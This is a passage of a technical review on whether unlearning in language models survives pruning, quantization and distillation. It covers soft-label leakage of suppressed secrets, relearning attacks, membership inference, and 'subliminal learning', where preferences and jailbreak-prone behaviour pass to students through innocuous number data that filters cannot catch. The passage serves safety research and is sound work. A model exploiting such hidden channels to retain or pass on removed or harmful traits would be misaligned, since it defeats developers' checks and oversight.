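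Developers do this because inherited weights improve the student's performance. In *SlimQwen*, a study for Alibaba's Qwen team, Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained the same small architecture from different starting points with the same training budget. After distillation, a randomly initialized student averaged 61.7 across eight benchmarks, while a pruned copy of the teacher averaged 73.5. A pruned copy trained on ordinary text without a teacher still averaged 70.0, so the starting weights mattered more than the teacher in that comparison.

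*On the creation of narrow AI* (2025) also found that pruning and retraining a 1-billion-parameter Llama model was a much more efficient way to make a model specialised in Python than distilling a larger Llama into a newly initialised model. The Minitron recipe that Bielik follows needs less than 3% of the original pretraining data.

Recent production models use this approach on a large scale. Mistral AI's *Ministral 3* (2026) describes models with 14, 8 and 3 billion parameters, all derived from the 24-billion-parameter Mistral Small 3.1. Mistral pruned this parent to 14 billion parameters and repaired the pruned model by distilling from the parent. It then pruned and repaired the result to make the 8-billion model, and did the same again to make the smallest. According to the paper, the whole procedure can be seen as "continual pretraining of the parent model with weight pruning". Mistral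 also copied the parent's image-processing component exactly into the students and kept its weights frozen, so anything stored there passed on unchanged.

*NVIDIA Nemotron Nano 2* (2025) reports a similar process for a single model. NVIDIA removed six of the 62 layers from a finished 12-billion-parameter model and narrowed the rest, leaving 8.9 billion parameters. It then trained the smaller model by distillation from the original on about 136 billion tokens.

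Unlearning before a planned distillation adds little cost, but the argument for it assumes a fresh student. Mistral's and NVIDIA's students were pruned copies, so adding an unlearning step to either pipeline would leave open whether the hidden knowledge survived in the inherited weights. Switching to random weights would avoid this, but the Qwen results suggest that it would cost a good deal of quality unless the company also paid for much more training. (These reports all come from developers who publish their models' weights, and companies that keep theirs private may do things differently.)

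A pruned student can also learn from more than one teacher. After pretraining, Mistral fine-tuned its instruction-following models to match the probabilities of a second teacher, Mistral Medium 3. Removing knowledge from Mistral Small alone would have left Mistral Medium 3 as a possible source of the same knowledge.

### Whether unlearning survives pruning

Pruning might remove suppressed knowledge or leave it in place. NVIDIA chose which layers to remove by deleting each one in turn and measuring how much the model's outputs changed. Suppressed knowledge has little effect on outputs, so a component that held nothing else would be an early candidate for deletion. But many abilities probably share components, and a component that also supports something useful would stay.

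*PruneForget* (Tai, Zheng and Yeh, 2026) applies the first idea by using the forget examples to choose which parameters to prune. Its rationale is that unlearning and compression both call for deleting the parameters that encode those examples. In image classifiers and image generators, this method removed the examples' influence and made the models smaller. But developers who prune only for size, as Mistral and NVIDIA did, do not choose parameters this way.

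Pruning destroys some abilities. *On the Limits of Layer Pruning for Generative Reasoning* (2026) examined a Llama model that had half its layers removed and was then trained by distillation on about 94 billion tokens. Even after further fine-tuning, the model kept only 49% of its original accuracy on school mathematics problems and 34% on a programming test. The paper treats this as suggestive evidence because the model differed from those in its own experiments in several ways. Even if a model scores low on a task, its weights may still give it a head start in relearning that task.

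As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published a direct test, in which researchers would unlearn something in a language model, prune a copy of the unlearned model, distil the unlearned model into the pruned copy and then run a relearning attack. The closest evidence concerns quantization, another form of compression, which stores each weight with less precision. A 4-bit format allows only 16 values. If those values lie 0.02 apart, an original weight of 0.043 and an unlearned weight of 0.047 both round to 0.04, and the change that unlearning made is lost.

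*Quantization-Robust Unlearning through the Lens of Retain-Forget Loss Landscapes Interaction* (Wang, Deng and colleagues, 2026) reports that compression can weaken unlearning substantially, and by more than it harms general ability. *Forgetting That Sticks* (2026) cites an earlier study in which 4-bit quantization recovered up to 83% of the forgotten knowledge. In its own tests, some of the knowledge came back after every gradient-based unlearning method, though the increases were small (0.06 to 0.07).

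Pruning changes weights differently, so these figures don't apply to it, but they do show that suppression can fail when a developer compresses a model for ordinary engineering reasons. Distillation from the unlearned teacher would then push a pruned student's outputs back towards suppression, which might hide the failure from anyone who tested only the outputs.

### A separately pretrained student

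Some students are pretrained before they learn from the teacher. NVIDIA, for example, fine-tuned its 12-billion-parameter model on answers written by DeepSeek-R1 and a Qwen3 model from Alibaba before using it as the parent of a smaller model. In *Learning beyond Teacher* (2026), a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model taught mathematical reasoning to existing Qwen3 models of 1.7 and 4 billion parameters.

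A student like this may have learned the knowledge from its own pretraining data, even if its teacher no longer has it. Suppose that DeepSeek had removed all knowledge of a toxin from R1. NVIDIA's model might still have learned about the toxin from web pages that NVIDIA collected, so a certificate of removal for R1 would not be evidence that the student's weights lack the knowledge.

Training on the teacher's outputs is also unlikely to erase the student's existing knowledge. If the training data covers only mathematics, nothing in it penalises the student for retaining knowledge about toxins. If the data includes questions about toxins, the student may learn to copy the teacher's uninformed answers, but this only suppresses the knowledge without erasing it.

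Many reasoning models now learn by on-policy distillation, in which the student writes its own answers and the teacher's probabilities for them serve as the training signal. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Direct On-Policy Distillation* (2026) describes this as the dominant way to distil such models. The training covers only what the student writes in response to the chosen prompts, so it doesn't directly correct knowledge that those prompts don't bring out.

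The same paper proposes Direct-OPD, a method that depends even less on what the teacher lacks. It transfers only the difference between the teacher's probabilities before and after reinforcement learning. If the teacher lacked a piece of knowledge both before and after, the difference would contain little about it, so the transfer would not train the student to forget it.

### Distilling a model back into itself

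Some unlearning methods use distillation but start the student as the complete original model (α = 0 in UNDO's terms). In *DUET*, the teacher is that same model with a prefix in its prompt. Training moves the student's scores for the teacher's roughly 1,000 most likely next tokens towards the teacher's, so that the student behaves as if the prefix were always there.

DUET needs very little data. For the Harry Potter test, it used 100 questions about the books and 100 about other subjects, about 2,200 tokens in all. The student scored 6.0 on the 500 test questions, and only 7.3 under the prompt that had overridden the teacher's refusals. DUET also worked on WMDP, cutting a 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy on the biology questions from 64% to 29% without lowering its MMLU score.

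Merchant and Levy (2026), in *Divergence Decoding*, build their teacher from three models. They train one small model on the forget material, or on the forget and retain material together, and another on the retain material alone. The difference between the two then corrects the large model's score for each possible next token:

corrected score = large model's score + α × (retain model's score − forget model's score)

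This α sets the strength of the correction and is unrelated to the one in UNDO. Suppose the large model gives a forbidden name a score of 8, the model trained on forget material gives it 6, and the retain-only model gives it 2. With α = 1.5, the corrected score is 8 + 1.5 × (2 − 6) = 2. A harmless word that both small models score equally keeps its original score.

To avoid running three models for every answer, Merchant and Levy also distil the corrected probabilities back into the large model, using the forget set as training text. On TOFU, a benchmark about invented authors, extracting answers from the distilled model was as hard as extracting them from a model retrained without the data, even when the test drew many answers to each question. Merchant and Levy also found that the training signal was strongest in the middle layers, where earlier research suggests that models store facts.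 They take this as a sign that distillation does more than adjust the final layers. This is encouraging, but it shows where training acts on the weights, not whether the old facts are gone.

The main experiments in both papers test the models' responses to prompts and don't include a relearning attack. *DUET* acknowledges that it is hard to tell whether a model has lost its knowledge or only refuses to answer.

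## Knowledge in the teacher's probabilities and the training text

The Korean and arithmetic experiments with fresh students mostly succeeded because the teachers' outputs revealed very little. A teacher whose outputs reveal more can pass on some of its hidden knowledge, even if it never gives the forbidden answer. The student can also learn that knowledge from the training text.

### A secret in small probabilities

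In Foote's example, a company has two data centres, one public and one secret. Suppose that unlearning has made the secret town much less likely without fully removing the knowledge, so that after the words "The company has a data centre in", the teacher gives the public town 45%, the secret town 5%, and each of 5,000 unrelated towns 0.01%. The secret town is still 500 times as likely as any unrelated town, but a test that checks only the teacher's most likely answer would miss this, because that answer is the public town.

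Minimizing the loss trains the student to copy this difference. If a student gives the secret town 0.01%, the same as each of the other 5,000, and adds the remaining 4.99 percentage points to the public town, the secret town's term in the loss is 0.05 × ln(0.05/0.0001) = 0.311, and the total KL divergence is 0.263. The student can bring the divergence to zero only by raising the secret town to 5%. Anyone who knows the public town and can see the student's probabilities can then identify the secret town, because it is the second most probable.

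Unlearning can also overshoot. If the teacher gives the secret town a probability of one in 100 million, the town stands out as too unlikely. But a student that still gives it the usual 0.01% has a divergence of only about 0.0001, about 2,600 times smaller than before. Forward KL therefore transmits a probability that is too high much more strongly than one that is too low. This makes it less likely that a student would learn Korean by inverting the predictions of a GradDiff teacher.

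In a real training run, the sentence would be one of many millions, and a small student might never fit the 5% accurately. The example shows what the loss rewards, but how much a given student learns has to be measured in experiments.

### Soft labels and sampled tokens

A student that learns from sampled tokens instead of soft labels sees only one town per draw. In 20 draws, the secret town is expected once, alongside about ten unrelated towns that also appear once each, so the student can't distinguish it from them. In 1,000 draws, the secret town would appear about 50 times and hardly any unrelated town more than twice, so the student could learn the difference. If the teacher always writes its most likely word (greedy decoding), its text names only the public town, no matter how much it writes.

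*Memorization Dynamics in Knowledge Distillation for Language Models* (Borkar, Chadha and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where text leaked more than soft labels, contrary to this reasoning. The researchers fine-tuned a 12-billion-parameter teacher on a million passages of web text and used it to train two 1.4-billion-parameter students. One student was trained to match the teacher's probabilities on the passages. The other was trained on text that the teacher generated by greedy decoding from the first 50 tokens of each passage. The researchers counted a passage as memorised if a model, given those 50 tokens, reproduced the next 50 exactly.

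Both students memorised about 0.07% of the passages, compared with 0.17% for a model of the same size trained directly on the text. Most of the passages the students memorised were easy ones that the directly trained model had also memorised. To isolate the teacher's contribution, the researchers counted passages that the teacher and student had both memorised but the directly trained model had not. The soft-label student had 18 of these, and the student trained on the teacher's text had 50.

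A likely reason is that training on sampled text pushes a small student to put all its probability on each chosen word, even in passages it can't model well, whereas soft labels let it spread its probability more evenly. The temperature may also have contributed. Borkar and colleagues set it to 2 for the soft labels, and in their tests a higher temperature reduced memorisation.

The two findings concern different kinds of knowledge. A passage that the teacher reproduces word for word can reach the student through generated text, perhaps more readily than through soft labels. Soft labels also preserve faint preferences among unlikely answers, which are lost in greedily decoded text. Unlearning is meant to stop verbatim reproduction, so these faint preferences are the larger worry with an unlearned teacher. However, Borkar and colleagues did not use unlearned teachers, and their students started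 from pretrained weights.

### Failures with arithmetic and children's stories

The clearest sign of leakage from an unlearned teacher is in the arithmetic test, where a fresh student of the RMU teacher quickly relearned multiplication and division. Lee and colleagues trace this to the teacher, which RMU left with 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on multiplication and division. MaxEnt achieved 80% and 1.3%. No other RMU setting came close to MaxEnt. A gentler one left 76% accuracy on addition and subtraction but 23% on multiplication and division, while a harsher one left 44% and 2.5%.

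Accuracy counts only a model's top answer, so a teacher with 6.8% accuracy may still give correct answers substantial probability. For example, when asked for 7 × 8, a teacher might give 54 a probability of 10%, 56 a probability of 8%, and every other number far less. The test would mark this wrong, but a student that copies the probabilities would learn that 56 is one of the two most likely answers. The researchers did not publish the probabilities their RMU teacher gave to correct answers, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed. The failure also concerns only one of six combinations of method and task.

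Lee's condition in *bitter lessons from distillation robustifies unlearning* is that a teacher's outputs express only permitted behaviour. The RMU teacher did not meet this condition, and its score on forbidden questions was a poor measure of how far it fell short.

The same researchers had another failure with TinyStories, a collection of very simple stories for training small language models. They used unlearning to remove a small teacher's ability to tell stories involving trees, then distilled the teacher into a small student. A relearning attack easily restored the ability in the student. They expected a model trained in the ordinary way on stories without trees to resist such an attack.

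A separate preliminary test on such stories used an unchanged teacher and filtered the forget material out of the distillation text. The student still performed well on that material before any attack. The same approach worked for Korean.

| How the student learned | Korean | Children's stories |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on filtered text | Resisted relearning | Researchers expected it to resist |
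| Distillation from the original teacher on filtered text | Worked | Failed |
| Distillation from an unlearned teacher | Resisted relearning much better than the teacher | Open to relearning |

The difference comes from where the teacher's knowledge appears in its probabilities. A bilingual model gives Korean words almost no probability in the middle of an English sentence, so its knowledge of Korean appears only on Korean text. Once a filter removes that text, the teacher's probabilities no longer convey Korean to the student. In stories, knowledge about trees is not confined to text that mentions them. The sentence "The bird flew up and landed on the roof" passes the filter because it mentions no tree, but the teacher may give "tree" a probability of 60% just before the last word. From thousands of sentences like this, a student can learn that birds land in trees, children climb them and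 apples grow on them. In ordinary training, the target would be "roof", and the student would learn none of this.

An unlearned teacher has the same weakness if, as Roger suspected of RMU, its predictions change only on text it identifies as forget material. To avoid this, it would have to lower the probability of "tree" in every story where a tree might have appeared, including those that contain none. Foote expected filtering to work better the less the contexts of forget and retain material overlap. That seems right, which is discouraging for removing dangerous knowledge, because a paragraph of ordinary chemistry can lead up to a dangerous next step as naturally as to a harmless one.

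Exact passages are easier to filter. Borkar and colleagues removed from the training text the 706 passages that their soft-label student had memorised, then trained a new student from the same teacher, which still retained those passages. The new student memorised only four passages, none of them among the 706. A simple classifier that used the teacher's predictions and how well each text compressed could also have identified the risky passages in advance. It found every memorised passage in its test samples, with few false alarms. But a student that cannot reproduce 50 tokens exactly may still have learned the facts in them.

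### Answers the student never saw

*Dataset distillation for memorized data*, a June 2025 paper by Freya Behrens and Lenka Zdeborová, provides the most detailed evidence that a teacher's probabilities can reveal material absent from the student's training examples. It tests whether soft labels pass on facts that a teacher has memorised, as distinct from general rules. Behrens and Zdeborová assigned labels at random, so that no student could work out a missing answer from a general rule.

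Their simplest test used points on a plane, each with one of three random labels. A small neural network, the teacher, memorised all the labels. The researchers then trained students on 60% of the points and tested them on the other 40%. A student trained on the bare labels got about 30% of the held-out points right, roughly what guessing would achieve, while one trained on the teacher's soft labels for the same points got about 50%.

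A student can use a teacher's probabilities to recover an answer that is missing from its training data. Suppose a teacher with two weights scores an input (x₁, x₂) as w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ and answers "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e^(−score)). It has memorised three arbitrary answers: yes for (1, 0), no for (0, 1) and yes for (1, 1). The student sees only the first two. From the bare answers, it can infer only that w₁ is positive and w₂ is negative, which leaves the third answer open. The soft labels, which are the teacher's probabilities of "yes", are 88% and 27%, corresponding to scores of 2 and −1. So w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1, which gives (1, 1) a score of 1 and the answer "yes".

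The same thing happens with more weights. A linear teacher with d weights can memorise up to about 2d random yes-or-no answers, but a student needs only d of its scores to solve for the weights. Behrens and Zdeborová tested a teacher with 1,600 weights and gave the student its scores on 80% of the items. Once the teacher had memorised about 2,000 answers, the student recovered at least 99% of the held-out ones. They calculated the student's weights directly from the teacher's scores, so the leak did not depend on the student's starting weights.

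Networks with a hidden layer leaked in two ways. Some students memorised the soft labels and did somewhat better than chance on held-out items. Others, given enough data, learned the same function as the teacher, and their accuracy on held-out items jumped to 100% during training.

A further test used addition modulo 113, in which sums wrap around at 113, so 100 + 20 gives 7. The teacher, a one-layer transformer, trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. The researchers took an early version that had memorised its training pairs but had not discovered the rule, and trained students on part of those pairs. The students picked up what the teacher had memorised without learning to add. They did better on memorised pairs held out from their own training than on pairs the teacher had never seen. With a large enough share of the data, they reached 100% on the held-out memorised pairs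 but did as badly as the teacher on the pairs it had never seen.

These results came from soft labels at a temperature of 10. At a temperature of 0.1, the labels were almost the same as bare answers, and the students' performance no longer depended on the teacher. With enough data, the students discovered the addition rule that the teacher had missed. Very high temperatures also destroy the information because they give every option nearly the same probability.

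Finally, the researchers trained GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI released in 2019, on 6,000 sequences of three random numbers, each paired with one of 1,000 random classes. Students trained on 20%, 50% and 80% of the sequences classified 21%, 52% and 65% of the held-out ones correctly, compared with 0.1% for guessing. These students were pretrained, but pretraining could not have taught them random pairings. An earlier workshop paper, *Knowledge Distillation for Random Data* (Behrens, 2025), reported similar leakage when students learned from the similarities between a teacher's internal representations, and when the data were real but randomised.

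None of these teachers had gone through unlearning. They would have answered the held-out questions correctly, and the researchers withheld those questions only from the student. The paper therefore shows that a student can still learn material withheld from its data, but not that knowledge suppressed in the teacher passes to the student in the same way.

The two-weight teacher suggests when removed knowledge might leak to the student. Suppose a developer "unlearns" the third answer by adding a rule that outputs 50% whenever the input is exactly (1, 1). The teacher's other outputs stay the same, so a student trained on the first two points still finds w₁ = 2 and w₂ = −1. It doesn't learn the rule, so it answers yes to the third. If the developer had changed the weights instead, the student would have copied the changed weights. Including (1, 1) in the student's training with its new target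 of 50% would also have helped prevent the leak, as including Korean text with flat targets may have done in the experiments by Lee and colleagues.

The paper's experimental conditions also favoured leakage. The students usually saw a large share of what the teacher had memorised, and the teachers knew little else. A language model's soft labels have to encode far more than 6,000 pairings. The 2026 conference version of *Dataset distillation for memorized data* raises the privacy risk and adds that the effect depends strongly on the amount of data relative to model size.

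Temperature is not a dependable safeguard, because raising it made Behrens and Zdeborová's students recover more held-out answers but made Borkar and colleagues' students recite fewer passages. The difference may come from what each study tested. Reciting a passage depends on the most likely word at each step, a signal that a higher temperature weakens, whereas reconstructing the teacher's function depends on the whole pattern of small probabilities, which a higher temperature amplifies.

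Behrens and Zdeborová also looked for where the information was stored. When they removed every example of one class from the student's data, the student could still recognise some held-out members of that class. Deleting the class's entry from all the other soft labels hurt performance badly. This matches the children's stories, where removing the text did little because the teacher's targets on the remaining text still contained the answer. Deleting the smallest entries from each soft label also reduced the leak. The researchers suggest that keeping only the teacher's few most likely answers, a common way to save storage, may block it. That would not protect the secret town, which is the teacher's second most likely answer.

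### Inputs close to the forgotten examples

A teacher that has thoroughly suppressed its forget set may still respond to slightly altered versions of it. Hsu, Niroula and colleagues (2026), in *The Unseen Threat*, call this residual knowledge. They altered the forgotten pictures too slightly for a person to notice, then compared how unlearned image classifiers and classifiers retrained without those pictures responded. The unlearned model sometimes recognised an altered picture that the retrained one did not. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs in ten categories, over 7% of the forgotten pictures showed residual knowledge under a perturbation of about 0.03.

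The problem can arise even when an unlearned model is formally certified as statistically close to a retrained one, because such certificates concern the original examples and guarantee little about inputs near them. Hsu and colleagues prove that, with inputs as high-dimensional as images, some disagreement between the two models near an example is practically unavoidable. Their proof assumes that the models agree on at most half of all possible inputs, so the word "inevitable" in their abstract applies only under that condition. As a remedy, they propose searching for altered pictures that the unlearned model still recognises and fine-tuning it to stop recognising them.

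Distillation is at risk because a large training set contains many near-variants of whatever the developer removed. If the teacher no longer predicts a forgotten sentence but predicts its paraphrases as before, a student will learn from the paraphrases. Hsu and colleagues did not distil their models, and changing pixels is different from rewording a sentence. But the Microsoft study in which rewording recovered forgotten facts suggests that language models have a similar weakness, though it tested the unlearned models and not their students.

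### Membership inference on students

Privacy researchers studied a related question before unlearning researchers did. Many people assumed that a company could protect private records by training a teacher on them and releasing only a student, which is never trained on the records directly. In 2023, Jagielski, Nasr and colleagues tested this assumption with membership inference, an attack that tries to tell whether a particular record was in a model's training data. They found that distillation alone gave only limited privacy in several domains. Attacks on a private dataset could work even if nobody had queried the model on the actual training records.

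*Unveiling Graph Copycats* (Agbaje, Anjum and colleagues, 2026) later presented the first membership attacks on students of graph neural networks, which process data about connections, such as who knows whom in a social network. Borkar and colleagues' low rates of inherited recitation are more reassuring, but a student may reveal that a patient's record was in the teacher's data without being able to reproduce a line of it. If everyone in the dataset has a particular illness, knowing that a patient's record was included is enough to reveal their diagnosis.

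Research on benchmark cheating provides some evidence that distillation can keep a teacher's knowledge from reaching the student. A developer could train a teacher on a test's answers, then distil it on other data to give the student an unfair advantage without showing it the test. *Knowledge Distillation as Decontamination?* (Luo et al., 2026) concludes that distillation mostly removes this advantage in classification tasks, with rare exceptions. But on two benchmarks where the student's advantage had been negligible, it grew when the researchers deliberately made the training data less like the test data.

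None of these teachers had unlearned their private or leaked data, so the results show that distillation alone keeps some of it from reaching the student. They don't show how much an unlearning step would add.

### Knowledge restored by the training text

The text that a student reads can restore knowledge even if the teacher's probabilities contain none. Lee and colleagues used the teacher's outputs as the student's only target. Many distillation recipes also include the ordinary loss on the actual next word:

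loss = λ × KL(p ‖ q) + (1 − λ) × (−ln q(actual next word))

The first part rewards agreement with the teacher, the second rewards predicting the raw text, and λ sets the balance. Suppose λ is 0.9, the teacher is a perfect MaxEnt teacher and the text is Korean. The teacher's share of the target gives each of the 256,000 tokens about 0.00035%. The raw text adds 10 percentage points to the token that comes next. If a token follows a phrase 30% of the time in Korean, the student learns to give it about 3%, thousands of times more than a random token gets. A developer relying on an unlearned teacher therefore has to drop the raw-text loss, at least on forget material.

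Dropping it doesn't make the text harmless, because the teacher's probabilities also depend on the text. *Decoupling Knowledge Forgetting and Refusal Learning in MLLM Unlearning* (2026) describes the problem in models that answer questions about images. Its teacher is a frozen copy of the model with a prompt stating that the requested information is unknown, and the student learns from the teacher's probabilities for answers the student has written. If the student has already written part of the forgotten answer, the teacher tends to complete it. Suppose the secret town is called New Harrow. The teacher may give the name almost no probability after "The data centre is in", but give "Harrow" a high probability after "The data centre is in New". Distilling those probabilities would restore what unlearning had removed, so the method masks the forbidden words in the teacher's output before distillation.

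A fresh student is unlikely to write "New" at that point by itself. But if a training document contains the full name, the document supplies the first half, and the teacher's probabilities may reveal the second. Masking can prevent this for names and other short answers. The ability to multiply or plan a synthesis has no comparable list of words to mask, because the same words occur in harmless text.

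Text written by a model can carry knowledge just as text written by people can. If the student trains only on the unlearned teacher's writing, it learns from whatever the teacher writes in response to the developer's prompts, including any forbidden material that an unusual prompt brings out. Developers also commonly add text from other models that have not been unlearned. In the WMDP test, 29% of the text that Lee and colleagues used to repair their damaged model was synthetic instruction data from versions of Llama, Gemma, Phi and Qwen. They used that text as input and took the targets from the unlearned teacher. If they had trained on it with the ordinary loss, the student would also have learned from those other models, and unlearning the teacher would not have affected what it learned from them.

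Training usually continues after distillation, and each later stage can teach the removed knowledge again. The attack that brought the arithmetic oracle to about 50% accuracy used roughly two million tokens, which is very few by the standards of commercial fine-tuning. A company that fine-tuned a clean student on chemistry papers to make it a better laboratory assistant could unintentionally restore the removed knowledge.

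## How traits pass through unrelated data

In the leaks described so far, the training text or the teacher's probabilities had a traceable connection to the knowledge. In July 2025, Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues reported a transfer with no visible connection, which they called subliminal learning. A language model instructed to love owls wrote lists of numbers, and a second model trained on those lists came to prefer owls too. If a preference can pass through numbers, a developer cannot rule out inheritance by reading the training data.

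### The number experiment

The teacher is an ordinary chat model with a system prompt (an instruction at the start of every conversation) telling it that it loves owls. Researchers ask it to continue thousands of short number sequences. In one example from *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning* (Feng, Springer and colleagues, 2026), the request supplies 192, 437, 362, 144 and 711, and the teacher's continuation begins 654, 823, 571. A filter discards every answer that contains anything except numbers in the requested format. The researchers then fine-tune a second copy of the same model on the remaining requests and answers, without the system prompt. When they ask this student for its favourite animal, it often names the owl.

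*Why Ghost Outputs Teach* (Li, Ying and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment with cats, using Alibaba's model Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. Before training, the model chose the cat in 3.1% of 2,000 answers. A control student, trained on numbers from a teacher with no special prompt, chose it in 2.9%, so fine-tuning on numbers did not create the preference by itself. The student of the cat-loving teacher chose it in 91.1%.

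Traits can also pass through data other than numbers. Brockers, Ventzke and colleagues (2026) recount in *Learning Through Noise* that traits in the original work also passed through computer code and written-out reasoning. Li and colleagues had their teacher that preferred cats answer medical questions instead, and the student still chose the cat 34.3% of the time. Harmful traits can pass too. König, Kazmi and colleagues, in *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation*, altered two teachers' behaviour, distilled them on benign data only, and tested the students on 100 prompts from JailbreakBench, a benchmark of harmful requests. The transfer ratio reached 0.61 for Qwen2.5 and about 0.3 for Llama 2.

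Cloud and colleagues found that traits largely failed to transfer through numbers when the teacher and student came from different base models. They also proved a theorem about students that share their teacher's starting weights. These results suggested that subliminal learning requires a shared initialization, so a freshly initialized student would not be affected.

### The shared-initialization theorem

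The core of the theorem takes only a few lines. Let θ be the weights that the teacher and student both start from, and suppose that acquiring the trait moved the teacher by a small amount to θ + Δ. Let f be the model's outputs on some training inputs, and let J be the Jacobian, a table of how much each output changes when each weight changes slightly. For a small Δ,

f(θ + Δ) ≈ f(θ) + JΔ

The student starts at θ and learns to match the teacher's outputs by minimising half the squared error, ½‖f(student) − f(teacher)‖². The gradient of this loss at the student's starting point is

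Jᵀ( f(θ) − f(θ + Δ) ) ≈ −JᵀJΔ

Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so with learning rate η the student's first step is ηJᵀJΔ. The inner product of this step with Δ shows whether the student is moving in the teacher's direction:

Δᵀ(ηJᵀJΔ) = η‖JΔ‖² ≥ 0

A squared length is never negative, so the step never points away from the teacher. It is perpendicular to Δ only if JΔ = 0, meaning that the teacher's change had no effect, to this approximation, on any of the outputs the student is copying. The derivation holds even if the inputs are unrelated to the trait.

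Suppose a model has two weights, a and b, and produces a number score of a + 2b and an animal score of 3a + b. Acquiring the trait raises the teacher's a by 0.3 and its b by 0.1, so its number score rises by 0.5 and its animal score by 1.0. The student copies only the number score. With a learning rate of 0.1, its first step raises a by 0.05 and b by 0.10, which also raises its animal score by 0.25.

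However, moving towards the teacher's weights doesn't always strengthen the trait. If the animal score were 3a − 2b, the same change would raise the teacher's score by 0.7, but the student's step would lower the student's score by 0.05. The 2025 theorem rules out this case by assuming that the teacher took a single small gradient step on the trait itself. The teacher's weights would then have moved in proportion to 3 and −2, say by 0.3 and −0.2. Copying the number score would now raise the student's animal score by only 0.01, compared with 1.3 for the teacher.

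The theorem also leaves out some cases that matter in practice. A system prompt does not change any weights, so in the number experiment Δ is zero and the argument does not directly apply. It does apply to teachers that acquired the trait through fine-tuning, which also pass it on, and unlearning changes weights too. Real training takes thousands of steps, and after the first one the student is at a new point with a different Jacobian. If the student starts from other weights, its outputs also differ from the teacher's for reasons unrelated to the trait, and training pushes it to reduce all of these differences. The theorem gives a condition under which the student moves towards the teacher, but does not show that students with other starting weights will not acquire the trait.

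### Alignment over many steps

Cloud and colleagues also built a much simpler version of the experiment using MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The network has one output for each digit and three extra outputs with no assigned meaning. The teacher learns to classify digits using only the digit outputs. The student starts from the teacher's initial weights and learns to match only the teacher's three extra outputs, on images of random noise. The student learns to recognise digits even though it is never trained on a digit or a label.

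In *Sustained Gradient Alignment Mediates Subliminal Learning in a Multi-Step Setting*, Kitkana and Arora (2026) used this version to examine what happens after the first step. Over 100 runs, the students reached an average accuracy of 55%, where guessing would give about 10%. At each step, they compared the direction that best matched the teacher's extra outputs with the direction that best improved digit recognition. The two agreed at least slightly on 78% of steps, but their average cosine similarity was only 0.0075, where 0 means perpendicular and 1 means identical.

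That tiny agreement accounted for the transfer. When Kitkana and Arora removed the part of each step that would have improved digit recognition, accuracy fell to 10%, although the students matched the extra outputs as well as before. Li and colleagues explain mathematically why such a weak signal can matter. The part of each update that favours the teacher's task accumulates, while most of the rest cancels out over time.

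Removing the aligned part requires knowing the trait and having data to measure it. A more practical defence, liminal training, penalises the student early on for departing from its original outputs. It slowed the transfer but left accuracy at 49%.

### Which starting weights have to match

Brockers and colleagues used the same digit task to test the rule about initialization. They divided the network into three parts: the hidden layers, a class head that computes ten digit scores from the last hidden layer, and an auxiliary head that computes the extra outputs from the same layer. They gave one part of the student new random weights before training the student on noise, and averaged each result over 20 runs.

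| Part of the student redrawn at random | Digit recognition after training on noise |
|---|---|
| None | Approached the teacher's, given enough extra outputs |
| First, second or both hidden layers | Weaker, but returned with enough extra outputs |
| Auxiliary head | Severely reduced |
| Class head | No better than guessing |

Transfer occurred between different architectures as long as the student and teacher shared both heads. It worked when the student had one more or one fewer hidden layer, and when the student was a convolutional network, which processes images through small sliding filters. But the student needed a capacity similar to the teacher's. Students with a much narrower first layer could not reproduce the teacher's signal, and those with a much wider one mostly overfitted the noise images.

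This works because both heads take the same hidden layer as input. The teacher's auxiliary head keeps its starting weights while the teacher learns digits, since that training never uses it. A student with the same auxiliary head can match the extra outputs only by reproducing part of the teacher's last hidden layer, however its own hidden layers were initialized. Each extra output is another combination of that layer's 256 values, so more outputs help the student reproduce the layer.

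The student then needs a class head that works with the layer it has reproduced. Training on noise never changes the student's class head, and the teacher's normally stays fairly close to its initial weights. If both heads started with the same weights, the student's can still classify the digits. A random head maps the same layer's values to classes arbitrarily, and nothing in the student's training corrects it.

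The auxiliary head tolerates more disturbance because the student can partly repair it during training. According to the paper's formula, noise as large as the head's weights reduces the agreement between the student's first updates and the teacher's to at most 71% of its usual value. But the repair depends on the student's hidden layers starting out the same as the teacher's. If both the hidden layers and the auxiliary head are random, the theory predicts the student will learn a scrambled version of the teacher's representation, and transfer will fail.

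Brockers and colleagues changed the hidden layers and the heads separately and found that the heads matter most. Li and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In their digit experiment, accuracy fell from 75.16% to 9.52% when the student had a different initialization, and they call a shared initialization a strict prerequisite. The results are compatible if, as seems likely, the different initialization also changed the heads. A shared initialization normally gives the student the same hidden layers and heads as the teacher, so changing both at once cannot show which matters.

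A shared initialization isn't always enough for traits to transfer. Transfer collapsed in networks with a very wide last hidden layer, even though the teacher and student had started out identical, mainly because the student's auxiliary head drifted during training.

A fully fresh student has random heads as well as random hidden layers, so these results still favour it. But a developer who copies the teacher's output layer into an otherwise random student keeps the part that mattered most on MNIST. Language models use one output layer to score the whole vocabulary, with no separate heads for numbers and animals. Brockers and colleagues suggest that number tokens could act like the auxiliary head and animal tokens like the class head, but they did not test this.

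### What carries the preference in a language model

The digit experiment does not explain how a system prompt about owls affects a list of numbers. An early proposal was that some tokens are entangled, so that raising the probability of "owl" also raises that of a number such as 087. Schrodi, Kempf and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Understanding Subliminal Learning*, found that transfer does not need such entanglement. They traced it to divergence tokens, which occur at the rare positions where teachers with different preferences would produce different tokens. A teacher prompted to love owls and one prompted to love cats might continue a list mostly the same way but differ on the fourth number.

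These positions make up about 5% of the tokens, according to Brockers and colleagues. Leaving them out of the student's training removed most of the transfer. Fine-tuning a single early layer of the student was enough to produce the transfer, and paraphrasing the prompts was usually enough to suppress it. These results are good evidence about where the signal is in the data, but they don't explain why learning those particular numbers should make a model like owls.

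*Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (Blank, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) offers an explanation. A steering vector is a fixed set of values that researchers add to a model's internal activations to change its behaviour. Blank and colleagues computed one for the teacher by subtracting its average activations under a neutral prompt from its average activations under the animal prompt. As the student trained on the teacher's numbers, its activations shifted in a similar direction.

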